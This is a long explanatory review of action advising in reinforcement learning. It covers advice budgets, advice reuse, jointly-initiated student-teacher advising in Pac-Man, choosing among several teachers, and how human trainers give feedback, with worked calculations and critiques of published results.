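| Enduro | 67,198 | 54% | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 |
| Freeway | 104,770 | 85% | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| Pong | 72,581 | 68% | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 |

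Reusing advice helped most in Pong. In Enduro, a racing game, almost half of the predictions were wrong, but students still learned considerably faster than those that used each piece of advice only once, because a prediction only had to be better than the random move it replaced.

The same researchers extended this method in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*. The student also uses the network that predicts the advice to decide when to ask. It asks when the network's uncertainty about a state is high, because it has probably had no advice in a similar state. To set the threshold, the student takes the advised states for which the network predicts the right action and picks the uncertainty value that 90 percent of them fall below. It also reuses advice throughout training instead of only in place of random moves, which increased the amount of reuse about tenfold.

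They added these changes one at a time, which shows the effect of each. In the Atari game Q*bert, longer reuse raised the final score from 2,359 to 3,764, and adding better-timed questions raised it only to 3,814. In Seaquest, longer reuse raised the score from 7,851 to 8,083, and adding better-timed questions raised it to 8,614. The Seaquest differences are uncertain because each method had only three runs and the scores varied a lot between them. Sahir and colleagues also combined reuse with questions timed by the student's uncertainty. To their surprise, this did not outperform the earlier reuse methods.

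### Advice that covers many states

A teacher can make advice easier to reuse by explaining when it applies. *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) converts the teacher's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The student receives each piece of advice together with the questions and answers that led to it. If the explanation for going right is that a ghost is close on the left and the path on the right is clear, the student can follow the same advice whenever both conditions hold, regardless of where the food is. The student gradually assembles these explanations into its own tree.

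In a version of Pac-Man that always started from the same position, students learned well with only 10 pieces of advice. The gain was slight in a simulated football task. In a search-and-rescue task with 14 rooms, students reached the teacher's level after about 6,000 episodes. They needed nearly 12,000 with a teacher that had learned when to advise but gave no explanations. Guo and colleagues ran that comparison only once because it required so much computing.

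Explanations also let a student reject advice that doesn't fit its situation. Guo and colleagues trained a teacher in rooms without rubble and had it advise students in rooms where rubble blocked the way to victims. The students ignored advice whose explanation did not account for the rubble. They reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes, which neither training from scratch nor further training of the teacher's policy achieved consistently.

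Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, combined conditions of this kind with a rule for choosing questions. After each round of training, the student plays some test episodes and asks about the state in which its choice of action was most uncertain. The measure is the entropy of its policy:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the student takes action a in state s. In a state with three equally likely actions, the entropy is log 3, or about 1.10. In a state where one action has a probability of 98 percent and the other two have 1 percent each, it is about 0.11. The student would therefore ask about the first state. Entropy, like the gap between Q-values, can't show whether the choice matters.

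The expert names the preferred action and can add the conditions under which it applies. In the game Seaquest, for instance, the advice to move up applies whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen. This allowed budgets of only three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. In simplified versions of the games, the average reward in Seaquest was 110 with conditions and 40 with actions alone. The difference was smaller in Kangaroo, where the averages were 55 and 51.

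The researchers also checked the learned policies against sensible rules written by the language model GPT-5. In Seaquest, students satisfied 21 percent of the rules without advice, 44 percent with advice about actions, and 75 percent when they also received conditions.

Broad advice can also go wrong. When Golivand and colleagues gave a student the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" before training in Kangaroo, it learned to climb down so that it could climb up again. Their method raises the Q-value of an advised action above all others, so the student overvalued being on a ladder. Ordinary action advice avoids this problem because only the environment reward determines the Q-values.

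A student can also group similar states without explanations from the teacher. An earlier method sorted all states into a few clusters and shared advice within each. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, this method produced only two clusters for a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers, so very different positions could share the same advice. The study replaces the clusters with an encoder, a network that turns the last 16 states into a list of numbers. The student compares this list with the lists it stored with earlier advice. For the robot, it averages the actions from up to five matches that are similar enough.

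In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, students reused advice 18 times when they required exactly the same state, 6,032 times with clusters and about 28,000 times with the encoder. With the robot, students usually reused advice less with the encoder than with clusters but still learned faster early on, which suggests that the reused advice was more relevant. However, part of the gain may have come from the encoder's earlier training to predict a trained teacher's actions. A human teacher could rarely supply as much data as that training used.

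Later in training, reusing advice sometimes did harm. In a pole-balancing task with continuous actions, rewards fell after the early gains. With the robot, accepting less similar matches helped at first but then kept the student from settling on a good policy. Zhan and Taylor's proof that limited advice cannot harm final performance doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the advice eventually stops. A student can also reuse mistaken advice many times, and students remained sensitive to an adviser that was wrong 10 percent of the time.

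### Choosing among several teachers

A student with several teachers also has to decide which one to ask. In one experiment from *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, the goal in a grid maze moved every 10 episodes, and each of five teachers was an expert on one goal position. The student asked the teacher whose goal was closest to the current one. It reached the goal in 85 percent of episodes when the teachers were always available and always right, compared with 18 percent without teachers. When the teachers were available 60 percent of the time and right 60 percent of the time, it succeeded in 52 percent of episodes. When both rates were 20 percent, the teachers made no difference to the success rate.

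In a second experiment, all five teachers had learned to reach the same goal, but with different rewards. The student always chose the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Across 1,250 runs, it chose the teacher with the lowest goal reward 93 percent of the time.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step | Share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Reward | 100 | −0.1 | 1.49% |
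| Low Penalty | 10 | −0.01 | 5.35% for these three together |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 | |
| High Penalty | 10 | −1.0 | |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 | 93.16% |

The study explains this as a form of caution. Students often fail early in training, so a teacher with a small penalty per step builds up a better total than the others, gets chosen more often and stays ahead.

But the Low Penalty teacher has a smaller penalty than the Conservative teacher and a higher reward at the goal. On an 18-step route to the goal, the Low Penalty total would be 10 − 17 × 0.01 = 9.83, and the Conservative total would be 5 − 17 × 0.05 = 4.15. After 100 steps without reaching the goal, the totals would be −1 and −5. The Low Penalty teacher has the higher total in both cases, so small penalties can't explain why students chose the Conservative one. If the totals count the rewards of the student's own environment,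 the teachers' reward settings don't affect them.

The study also suggests that students prefer consistent teachers, but the selection rule doesn't measure consistency. The feedback loop could explain why a favoured teacher stays ahead, but not why the same teacher was nearly always favoured. The teachers also differed in where they started and how much they explored during their own training, and either difference could have affected the quality of their advice. Training them again with the reward settings swapped would show whether the rewards caused the preference.

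## How student and teacher decide together

*Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) leaves open whether the student or the teacher should choose when advice is given, because the student can better identify the gaps in its own knowledge, while the teacher understands the task better. In the jointly-initiated advising of Amir and colleagues, the student and the teacher each make part of the decision.

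### The joint procedure

Any rule for asking can go with any rule for advising. In the most successful combination, the student uses Ask Important and the teacher uses Correct Important. In each state, they go through these steps:

1. The student computes the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. If the gap is 50 or less, it acts alone and the teacher doesn't see the state.
2. If the gap is above 50, the student calls for the teacher's attention and announces the action it intends to take.
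3. The teacher looks at the state and computes the same gap from its own Q-values.
4. If the teacher's gap is above 200 and it would choose a different action from the student, it names its own choice and the student takes it. This uses up one piece of advice. Otherwise the teacher says nothing and the student does what it intended.
5. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching the next states and advises again where necessary, until the student is choosing the right action without help.
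6. The teacher then stops watching until the next call.

Once the advice budget is gone, the teacher stops watching for good.

The table follows a student through six states in a row, with invented numbers.

| State | Student's gap | Teacher's gap | Student intends the right action | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | no | The student acts alone |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | no | The student calls, but the teacher gives no advice |
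| 3 | 80 | 320 | no | The student calls and the teacher advises |
| 4 | 40 | 280 | no | The teacher is still watching and advises again |
| 5 | 35 | 250 | yes | The teacher sees that the student is right and stops watching |
| 6 | 45 | 300 | no | The student acts alone and makes a serious mistake |

The teacher looks at four of the six states and gives advice twice. The student called unnecessarily in state 2, so the teacher looked but gave no advice. The student would not have called in state 4, so the teacher could help there only because it had stayed after state 3. In state 6, the teacher had left and the student did not call it back. A teacher using Correct Important alone would have looked at all six states and given advice three times.

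A false alarm does less harm than a failure to call, because the teacher can ignore a false alarm but can't correct a mistake it never sees. So it makes sense for the student to call fairly freely and for the teacher to be strict about which calls it answers.

Amir and colleagues give two reasons for letting the teacher keep watching after giving advice. The teacher is already paying attention, so it can judge better than the student whether the next states also need advice, and it doesn't have to switch its attention as often. Adding this continued watching to the rules where only the student decides did not significantly change the results.

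### The Pac-Man experiment

The teacher was a program trained with the same settings as the student until its performance stopped improving. Both used the 7 carefully designed features. In the main comparisons, the student practised alone for 100 episodes before the teacher joined.

The researchers measured progress much as Torrey and Taylor had, with 30 test episodes after every 100 training episodes and 30 runs for each condition. They also counted the states the teacher looked at before it used up its advice budget. The paper doesn't state the size of this budget, but Torrey and Taylor, whose learning settings the researchers copied, let their Pac-Man teachers give 1,000 pieces of advice.

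The researchers tested whether two methods differed by running paired t-tests on their averages at successive points in training. These tests treat each point as separate evidence, although a student that is ahead after 300 episodes will probably still be ahead after 400. The very small p-values therefore make the results look more certain than they are, and the sizes of the differences are a better guide.

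### Teacher-initiated and student-initiated advising compared

The first experiment compared rules in which only the teacher or only the student chooses when the teacher gives advice. The teacher always knew the student's intended action when giving advice.

Correct Important was clearly the best rule for learning. After 200 episodes with the teacher, students averaged 3,055.64 points, compared with 2,688.03 under the next best rule. The best trained agents reach about 3,800 points in this game, so the extra 368 points closed about a third of the gap between the next best rule and those agents. All the other rules were better than no advice, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

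One of those other rules, Early Correcting, has the teacher correct every mistake from the start, important or not. It used up the budget within 10 episodes. The large gain therefore required the teacher both to know what the student was about to do and to save its corrections for states where they mattered.

The student-initiated rules needed far less of the teacher's attention. Correct Important required the teacher to look at 72,382 states. Ask Unfamiliar, the most demanding of the three student rules, required 6,359, less than a tenth as many. All the rules except Correct Important finished within 40 episodes.

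### Ask Important with Correct Important

The joint rule kept the learning gains of Correct Important. Students scored 18.5 points more on average than with Correct Important alone. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it is tiny when scores run into the thousands, and Amir and colleagues do not consider it substantial.

The teacher looked at 64,711 states instead of 72,382, or 10.6 percent fewer. But the teaching lasted longer, with the last advice coming after about 140 episodes, compared with 90 for Correct Important. The paper is inconsistent about the figure of 90.

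This works well for a driver who is in the car anyway. The driver looks at about 460 states per episode instead of about 800, and steps in the same number of times overall because both methods use the whole advice budget. An expert in a laboratory would be worse off, because the teaching period is more than 50% longer and the expert judges only a tenth fewer states in total.

The joint rule also required about ten times as many looks from the teacher as Ask Unfamiliar, in which the student decides alone. With a budget of 1,000, the teacher looked at about 65 states for every piece of advice it gave.

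In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa found a similar result for learning in the arcade game Frogger. Students averaged 41.78 points with the joint rule, 42.46 with Correct Important and 26.38 without advice. However, the joint rule had a budget of 5,000, while Correct Important had only 3,000.

### Why asking in half the states saves only a tenth

Until the advice budget ran out, students using Ask Important called the teacher in about half of all states. This does not halve the teacher's work, because the teacher misses some mistakes in the states it doesn't see. The budget therefore lasts longer, and the teacher has to remain available until it is gone.

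A simplified calculation shows how these effects balance. Let B be the advice budget and p the share of states in which the teacher would correct the student if it were watching. Under Correct Important, the teacher looks at every state, so the number of looks before the budget runs out is

B / p

Under the joint rule, let r be the share of all states in which the student calls, and q the share of the correctable states in which it calls. The student now passes through B/(pq) states before the budget runs out, and the teacher looks at a fraction r of them:

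rB / (pq)

This is r/q times as many looks as under Correct Important. The joint rule therefore saves attention only if q is larger than r, that is, if the student calls more often in states where it needs correcting than in general.

The table is for a budget of 1,000, assuming one state in 70 needs correcting and the student calls the teacher in half of all states. Under Correct Important, the teacher would look at 70,000 states.

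| Share of correctable states in which the student calls | States the student meets before the budget runs out | States the teacher looks at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 175,000 | 87,500 |
| 50% | 140,000 | 70,000 |
| 56% | 125,000 | 62,500 |
| 80% | 87,500 | 43,750 |
| 100% | 70,000 | 35,000 |

Even a student that never missed a correctable state would save the teacher only half the work, because it calls the teacher half the time. A student that calls the teacher in 40 percent of correctable states makes more work for the teacher than watching everything would.

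In the Pac-Man experiment, the joint rule took 64,711 looks against 72,382, a ratio of 0.89. With r at 0.5, this puts q at about 56 percent. The true q was probably higher, because the calculation assumes a constant rate of mistakes, but a student makes fewer as it learns, which also makes the budget last longer. The calculation also leaves out the states the teacher sees because it stays after giving advice. Still, the small saving suggests the student's calls were only moderately better than chance at finding the states where it needed help.

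### Asking at random

Amir and colleagues tested whether the student's choice of states mattered. They replaced Ask Important with a student that called the teacher with probability 0.5 in every state, which matched Ask Important's average rate. The teacher still used Correct Important.

The students that called at random learned less than those using Ask Important, and their teachers had to look at more states over a longer period. All these differences were statistically significant. A student that calls at random is as likely to call in a correctable state as in any other, so q equals r and the calculation above predicts no saving over Correct Important.

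This control separates the timing of the calls from their number. Without it, a strict teacher and a student that called often could alone explain why the joint rule worked. Experiments that fix how often advice arrives, such as those in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, can't separate the two.

### Calls that miss the important states

The other two joint rules combined Correct Important with either Ask Uncertain or Ask Unfamiliar. Students learned somewhat better with them than without advice, but significantly worse than the students that called at random, and they required more attention from the teacher.

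Ask Uncertain is a poor match for a teacher that advises only in important states. The student asks for help when the gap between its Q-values is below 30, and the teacher advises only when its own gap is above 200. A state can meet both conditions only if the student's estimates are far off. The teacher therefore usually finds nothing important to correct and saves its advice for states that the student may never show it.

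The unfamiliar states that Ask Unfamiliar looks for are not necessarily dangerous, and the most dangerous situations in Pac-Man, when ghosts are closing in, are fairly common. Amir and colleagues add that the simple distance between two states' features may be a poor measure of how similar the states are, and that a better measure would probably have to be designed for each task.

These failures depend on how the student's and teacher's rules combine. When the student alone decided when to get advice, learning did not differ significantly between Ask Important, Ask Uncertain and Ask Unfamiliar. A teacher that answers every call can still give useful advice about less important mistakes. If the teacher advises only in important states, most calls from an uncertain student produce no advice.

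Ask Important has the opposite weakness. The student often calls the teacher in unimportant states because its Q-values are inaccurate, but the teacher's own test filters out these calls. The teacher can't catch the important states where the student fails to call, because it never learns about them.

A student can also miss states because it rarely calls the teacher. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes this problem in language models. The researchers trained an adviser model to guide a larger model whose parameters they couldn't change. In one variant, the larger model could pause its work to request guidance at any time, but it rarely did. The paper attributes this to the lack of training that rewards the model for asking. A Pac-Man student avoids the problem because its threshold forces it to call whenever the gap is large enough.

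### Setting the student's threshold

The thresholds of 50 for the student and 200 for the teacher came from trial and error in the same game. With a human teacher, each trial would use up attention that the method is supposed to save.

A fixed threshold can also become too low, because Q-values usually change in size as the student learns. If they all start low and grow, the gaps between them tend to grow too. A gap of 50 might mark an unusually important state early on but an ordinary one later, so the student would call the teacher in more and more states.

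Boksi and Ravindran (2024), in *Inter-agent Transfer Learning in Communication-constrained Settings*, replaced the fixed threshold with a running average. The student asks for advice when the current state is at least as important as the average state it has met since its neural network's last update. After each update, it discards the old values and resets the threshold to 0, so that it compares only values from the same version of the network.

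Suppose the next four states after an update have gaps of 12, 30, 18 and 60. The student asks in the first state because 12 is above the threshold of 0, and the threshold becomes 12. It asks again in the second, and the threshold rises to 21, the average of 12 and 30. The third gap, 18, is below 21, so the student acts alone, and the threshold falls to 20. The fourth gap, 60, is above 20, so the student asks again.

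The student always asks about the first state after each update, however unimportant that state is. If the network updates every ten steps, the student will therefore ask about at least one state in ten until the budget runs out. A student could avoid this by waiting to ask until it has seen a few states.

Boksi and Ravindran tested the method in three simulated tasks: Mountain Car; Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum; and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. In all three, students taught this way reached the target score in fewer episodes than students without a teacher. They were also faster than students that received all their advice in the first steps of training, so the timing of the advice seems to have helped.

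Part of the gain over students without a teacher may come from how the students used the advice. They stored advised steps in a separate memory and at first learned only from these. The share of advised steps in each training batch then fell steadily to 10 percent by the middle of training. The teacher answered every question, so the study tests how the student decides when to ask but not how the teacher decides whether to answer.

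Amir and colleagues suggest, for future work, that the student could instead improve its calls by learning from the teacher's reactions. In their experiment, the teacher stayed silent after most calls, but the student did not learn from this. Silence meant that either the state was unimportant or the student's intended action was right. A student that recorded these silences could learn to avoid many unnecessary calls.

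Finding the states the student misses would be harder, because the teacher doesn't normally see them. But the teacher stays for a while after giving advice, and may then correct the student in a state where the student would not have called. In the six-state example, the student would learn from state 4 that its estimated gap of 40 was too low.

### Two figures for the same duration

The published paper gives the duration of Correct Important as 90 episodes in its explanation of how to read the attention curves and in the comparison with the student's rules, but as 50 episodes in the comparison with the joint rule, which lasted 140.

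Correct Important almost certainly lasted 90 episodes, not 50. Later in the paper, Amir and colleagues describe a "50 episode gap" between it and the joint rule, which lasted 140. The 50 in the earlier passage may be this gap, written by mistake in place of the duration.

The state counts also support a duration of 90 episodes for Correct Important. Its teacher watched 72,382 states, which is about 800 per episode over 90 episodes, or almost 1,450 over 50. With the joint rule, the student called the teacher in about half of all states, so 64,711 looks correspond to roughly 129,000 states in 140 episodes, or about 920 per episode. Both groups had similar scores, and students that play equally well should survive for about equally long. The 800 is fairly close to 920, while 1,450 would be hard to explain. Torrey and Taylor used the same features and the same threshold of 200, and their best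 Correct Important teacher spread its advice over 100 episodes.

With the correction, the joint rule looks better because it lengthens the teaching period by 56 percent instead of 180 percent. The durations are still approximate, since the researchers read them off the attention curves. The paper says they averaged attention after every 100 episodes, which would be too coarse to distinguish 90 from 50.

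### More practice before teaching

A robot or car sold to the public will usually have a basic policy before its owner starts to teach it, so Amir and colleagues also tested students that had practised alone for 300 episodes instead of 100. The methods ranked in much the same order, but the joint rule saved far more of the teacher's attention.

| | 100 episodes of practice | 300 episodes of practice |
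| --- | --- | --- |
| States saved by the joint rule | 7,671 | 92,163 |
| Extra episodes until the budget ran out | 50 | 10 |

The more experienced students had better Q-values, so they were better at recognising states where they needed the teacher. The joint rule took only a little longer than Correct Important to use up the same budget, which supports this. It would have taken much longer if the students had still missed a large share of the correctable states.

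The saving of 92,163 states is larger than the 72,382 that Correct Important needed in the first experiment, so Correct Important must also have become much more demanding. Cho (2022), in *Paper review*, notices this jump in the attention curves and suggests that a more practiced student may be harder to steer toward what the teacher wants.

A simpler explanation is that a better student makes fewer serious mistakes. Correct Important ends only when the budget is used up, and the teacher can use it only on mistakes, so the teacher has to watch for longer. In the earlier calculation, p becomes smaller and B/p grows. If a student needed correcting in one state in 200 instead of one in 70, a teacher with 1,000 pieces of advice would have to watch for 200,000 states.

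Part of the saving therefore comes from comparing the joint rule with a teacher that keeps watching even when the student hardly needs it. A human teacher would probably stop watching sooner. The experienced students also gained less from teaching because they had less left to learn. Letting the teacher leave once mistakes became rare might save as much attention as waiting for the student to call, but Amir and colleagues did not test such a rule.

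### Practice in a game without power pellets

In another version of the experiment, students practised for 150 episodes in a game without power pellets and then moved to the normal game.

Without advice, these students had not improved in the normal game by the end of the experiment. During practice, they had given low weights to the features connected with power pellets and edible ghosts, so they rarely went after either and had little chance to correct those weights. Zhan and Taylor's proof that limited advice can't raise a student's final performance applies only to learning that converges to the same result from any starting point, and it doesn't cover how long convergence takes.

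Students improved quickly with a teacher. Advice makes the student go to the power pellet and then to a ghost, where it collects the reward itself. The student's usual update then raises the weights of the features involved, which changes how it values power pellets throughout the maze.

Ask Important was still the best rule for calling the teacher, but Ask Unfamiliar did better relative to the others than in the main experiment. States near a power pellet were unfamiliar to these students because they had never encountered one during practice. These states were also important, so this time the unfamiliar states were often the ones where the teacher had something to correct. After 400 episodes, students using Ask Uncertain scored higher than those using Ask Unfamiliar but needed significantly more of the teacher's attention.

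This case is closer to many practical uses than a student that starts from nothing. A car that learned to drive in a city without trams would have to deal with them later, and it might estimate their importance as too low using its existing policy. A student's estimate of importance is least reliable in this situation, while a measure of unfamiliarity doesn't depend on knowing the rewards. Combining the two might work better than either alone. For example, the student could call the teacher if a state is important or very unlike anything in its training.

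### Sharing the intended action

In the joint procedure, the student tells the teacher what it is about to do. Amir and colleagues tested how much this message contributes by replacing Correct Important with Advise Important, which does not use the student's intended action.

Students learned significantly better when the teacher knew their intended action. This was true whether the teacher watched every state or waited for calls.

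But the teacher also had to pay attention for longer, because the budget lasted longer. Suppose one state in 14 is important and the student already chooses correctly in 80 percent of those. A teacher that doesn't know what the student intends to do will advise in every important state and use up 1,000 pieces of advice within 14,000 states. If it advises only when the student is wrong, it advises in one state in 70 and has to watch 70,000 states to use the same budget.

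Fachantidis and colleagues object that human players can't announce their moves. This matters less when a person teaches a program, because the program already computes its next action and can display it. The difficulty is that the person has to understand both the situation and the intended action before the program acts.

The joint procedure reduces the number of these messages because the student has to announce its action only when it calls the teacher or while the teacher is still watching. This also helps when the teacher is another program and communication has to be limited, for instance because a robot has little battery power.

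### Tasks where mistakes can be undone

Both halves of the best joint rule rely on state importance, so the rule shares that measure's main limit. Amir and colleagues expect state importance to work well in tasks like driving, where a single mistake can cause an accident, but not in tasks where an agent can easily undo its mistakes.

If an agent can undo any mistake with one extra step, the best and worst actions differ little in value, and by a similar amount in every state. A teacher with a high threshold would then hardly ever advise, and the student's calls for attention would reveal little about where it needs help. All the experiments used Pac-Man, so they can't show how well the alternatives would do in such a task.

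### A simulated teacher

The 2016 study used a simulated teacher and no human participants. The simulated teacher answered every call, judged the state immediately, and its performance never declined from fatigue, so the results show how well students learn if the teacher handles every call perfectly.

A person would also need another way to apply the teacher's half of the procedure, because the program compares its Q-values with a threshold of 200 and people don't have Q-values. Cho criticises the paper for not explaining how to define them for a human teacher. A driver can recognise danger and see that the car is about to do the wrong thing, which may be enough to replace both tests. But drivers will differ in what they consider dangerous or wrong, and this experiment doesn't show how much the student's learning depends on those judgments.

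The number of states may also be a poor measure of human effort. Pac-Man needs four moves to get from one food pellet to the next, so each state lasts only a moment. A student that called the teacher in half of these states would interrupt a person too often for them to look away in between. The person would end up watching the whole time, and the 10.6 percent saving would disappear. If the same number of calls came in a few long blocks, the person would be free between them. The study reports only the total number of states and the overall duration, not how the calls were spread out.

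## What happens when the teacher is a person

The teachers in most of the experiments so far were programs. Human teachers tend to treat a learning agent like a pupil or a pet. They encourage it and hint at what it should do next, even when they can only press a button for praise or blame. An algorithm that treats these signals as an ordinary numerical score can learn the wrong thing from a teacher who is trying to help.

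### Rewards used as hints

Several early systems let a person supply part of the agent's reward, on the assumption that people would reward the agent for what it had just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people also use rewards to guide the agent's next actions.

A companion paper with the same main title, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes how 18 people trained a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie ran on Q-learning and could pick up, put down and use objects in a small kitchen. The trainers could only use the mouse to send Sophie a score between −1 and 1, and to click on an object to show that the score was about it.

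The instructions described these scores as feedback. But eight of the 18 people gave fewer than half of their object-specific scores to the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen people rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up.

Q-learning applies a reward to the last action, even when the trainer means it as a hint about what to do next. If Sophie has just put down the eggs and the trainer rewards the bowl, the algorithm raises the Q-value of putting down the eggs. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore changed the program to accept guidance as well as feedback, and a second study with human trainers showed significant improvements on several measures of learning. In the design that Thomaz and colleagues had planned for guidance, the trainer right-clicks an object and the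 agent tries to choose an action involving it. This is close to action advice, except that the trainer specifies only the object.

On average, 69.8 percent of the trainers' rewards were positive. Most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still behaving badly. Some said in interviews that they expected Sophie to learn better from praise. Others may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

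Generous rewards cause trouble for an agent that maximises its total score. Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each step toward a goal and nothing for a step away from it. The agent can earn more by walking back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers often ran into such cycles when they treated human feedback as a reward.

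### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

Researchers responded by treating feedback as a comment on the agent's choice of action. This doesn't specify what the person compares the action with. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues had people online train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

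The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked through the forbidden area, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around it, and a third saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows how each group rated the first step of that round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
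| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and punish it if it was not. The group that had seen the bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two groups.

The advantage function from reinforcement learning describes this pattern:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the agent currently chooses each action. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus V(s), so it compares the action with what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 20 and 30. If the agent always takes the worst one, V(s) is 10 and the middle action has an advantage of 10. Once the agent always takes the best one, V(s) is 30 and the middle action has an advantage of −10. The best action then has an advantage of 0, which fits the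 observation that trainers give less praise for actions the agent already does reliably.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that uses the person's feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage, so praise makes the last action more likely and blame makes it less likely. An older method called TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction, which assumes that the same action in the same state always deserves the same feedback.

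The difference appeared in a test on a small wheeled robot. The trainer used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because the single reward was less than TAMER had predicted for staying and lowered that prediction below the one for moving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours. One of the researchers did the training, so this test shows what a trainer who understands the algorithm can achieve.

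### Naming an action or judging one

Action advice avoids much of this ambiguity, because "left" refers to the same action however well the agent is doing. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people are also better at giving this kind of advice. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each helped an agent in Mountain Car, where the car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Ten told the car to accelerate left or right, and ten judged its last action as good or bad.

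The people who named actions gave advice at almost twice as many of their opportunities as the people who judged actions, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, the people who judged actions can hardly have been right much more than half the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Reaction time may be one reason. Each step lasted half a second unless the person changed the speed, and MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so feedback on one action would often have been applied to the next.

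The task favoured naming actions because the researchers had explained the best solution to everyone in advance and there were only two directions to choose from. In a harder task, people may not know which action to name. Ten people per group is also too few to settle smaller questions. For example, the study reports that people who named actions felt the agent followed them better, but the p-value was 0.1146, the same value the researchers set as their threshold for significance.

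### Policy shaping

If people are going to judge actions, the student needs a way to use judgements that are sometimes wrong. Policy shaping treats each approval or disapproval as evidence about whether an action is right and keeps it separate from the environment reward. The method assumes that any one judgement is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a state, the probability that the action is good is

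C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This follows from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. If the action is good, each approval has probability C and each disapproval 1 − C. If it is bad, these probabilities swap. An approval and a disapproval therefore cancel out, so only the difference Δ between their counts matters.

With C = 0.9 and two more approvals than disapprovals, the probability is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. With C = 0.7, it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. With no feedback, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

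The student multiplies this probability by the probability its Q-values give the action, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose its Q-values give going right a probability of 0.7 and going left 0.3, and a teacher with C = 0.9 has twice approved of going left. The products are 0.3 × 0.99 for left and 0.7 × 0.5 for right, so the chance of going left rises from 30 to 46 percent. If the teacher has also disapproved once of going right, the factor for right falls to 0.1 and the chance of going left rises to 81 percent.

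The formula assumes that a teacher's mistakes are independent. But a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, so repeated approvals are weaker evidence than the formula implies. The virtual-dog experiment raises a related problem. A teacher may approve of a mediocre move five times while the student is doing badly, then disapprove of it later. The student will still count the move as probably good until the fifth disapproval, which brings the probability back to 0.5.

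### Human judges in Pac-Man

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers, who judged moves in videos of Pac-Man on two small boards with a single ghost. The character paused after each move to give them time to judge it. A simulated teacher judged the same moves by comparing them with one policy that always won. The researchers then trained students with each set of judgements, using C = 0.7, and averaged the students' scores over 1,000 training games.

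| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The researchers expected the simulated teacher to do better than people, but it did worse. This was because it disapproved of any move that differed from its own winning policy, including moves that would also have won, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. Correct Important has a similar weakness because it also overrules actions that are nearly as good as the teacher's choice.

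On average, people gave no feedback on 30 percent of the moves, so the researchers also tried counting silence as a judgement. Students learned better when silence counted as approval, even if the teachers had been told it would mean disapproval. But the moves in the videos were better than random ones, and approving of every move shown also worked better than disapproving of every one, so the result doesn't establish that people generally mean approval when they say nothing. People may be silent for different reasons, which matters for the suggestion that a student could learn from a teacher's silence after an unnecessary call.

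### People teaching an agent to play Frogger

A person naming actions in a fast game has to do so before the moment passes. Burn and colleagues dealt with this by letting the teacher stop the game and rewind it. In Frogger, the player guides a frog across a busy road and then over a river on logs and turtles. While watching the agent practise, the teacher could pause training, go back up to 50 states and take control from there. If the frog had just died, the 50 states were counted back from its death. The program also restored the agent's weights from the moment the teacher returned to, which erased whatever the agent had learned since.

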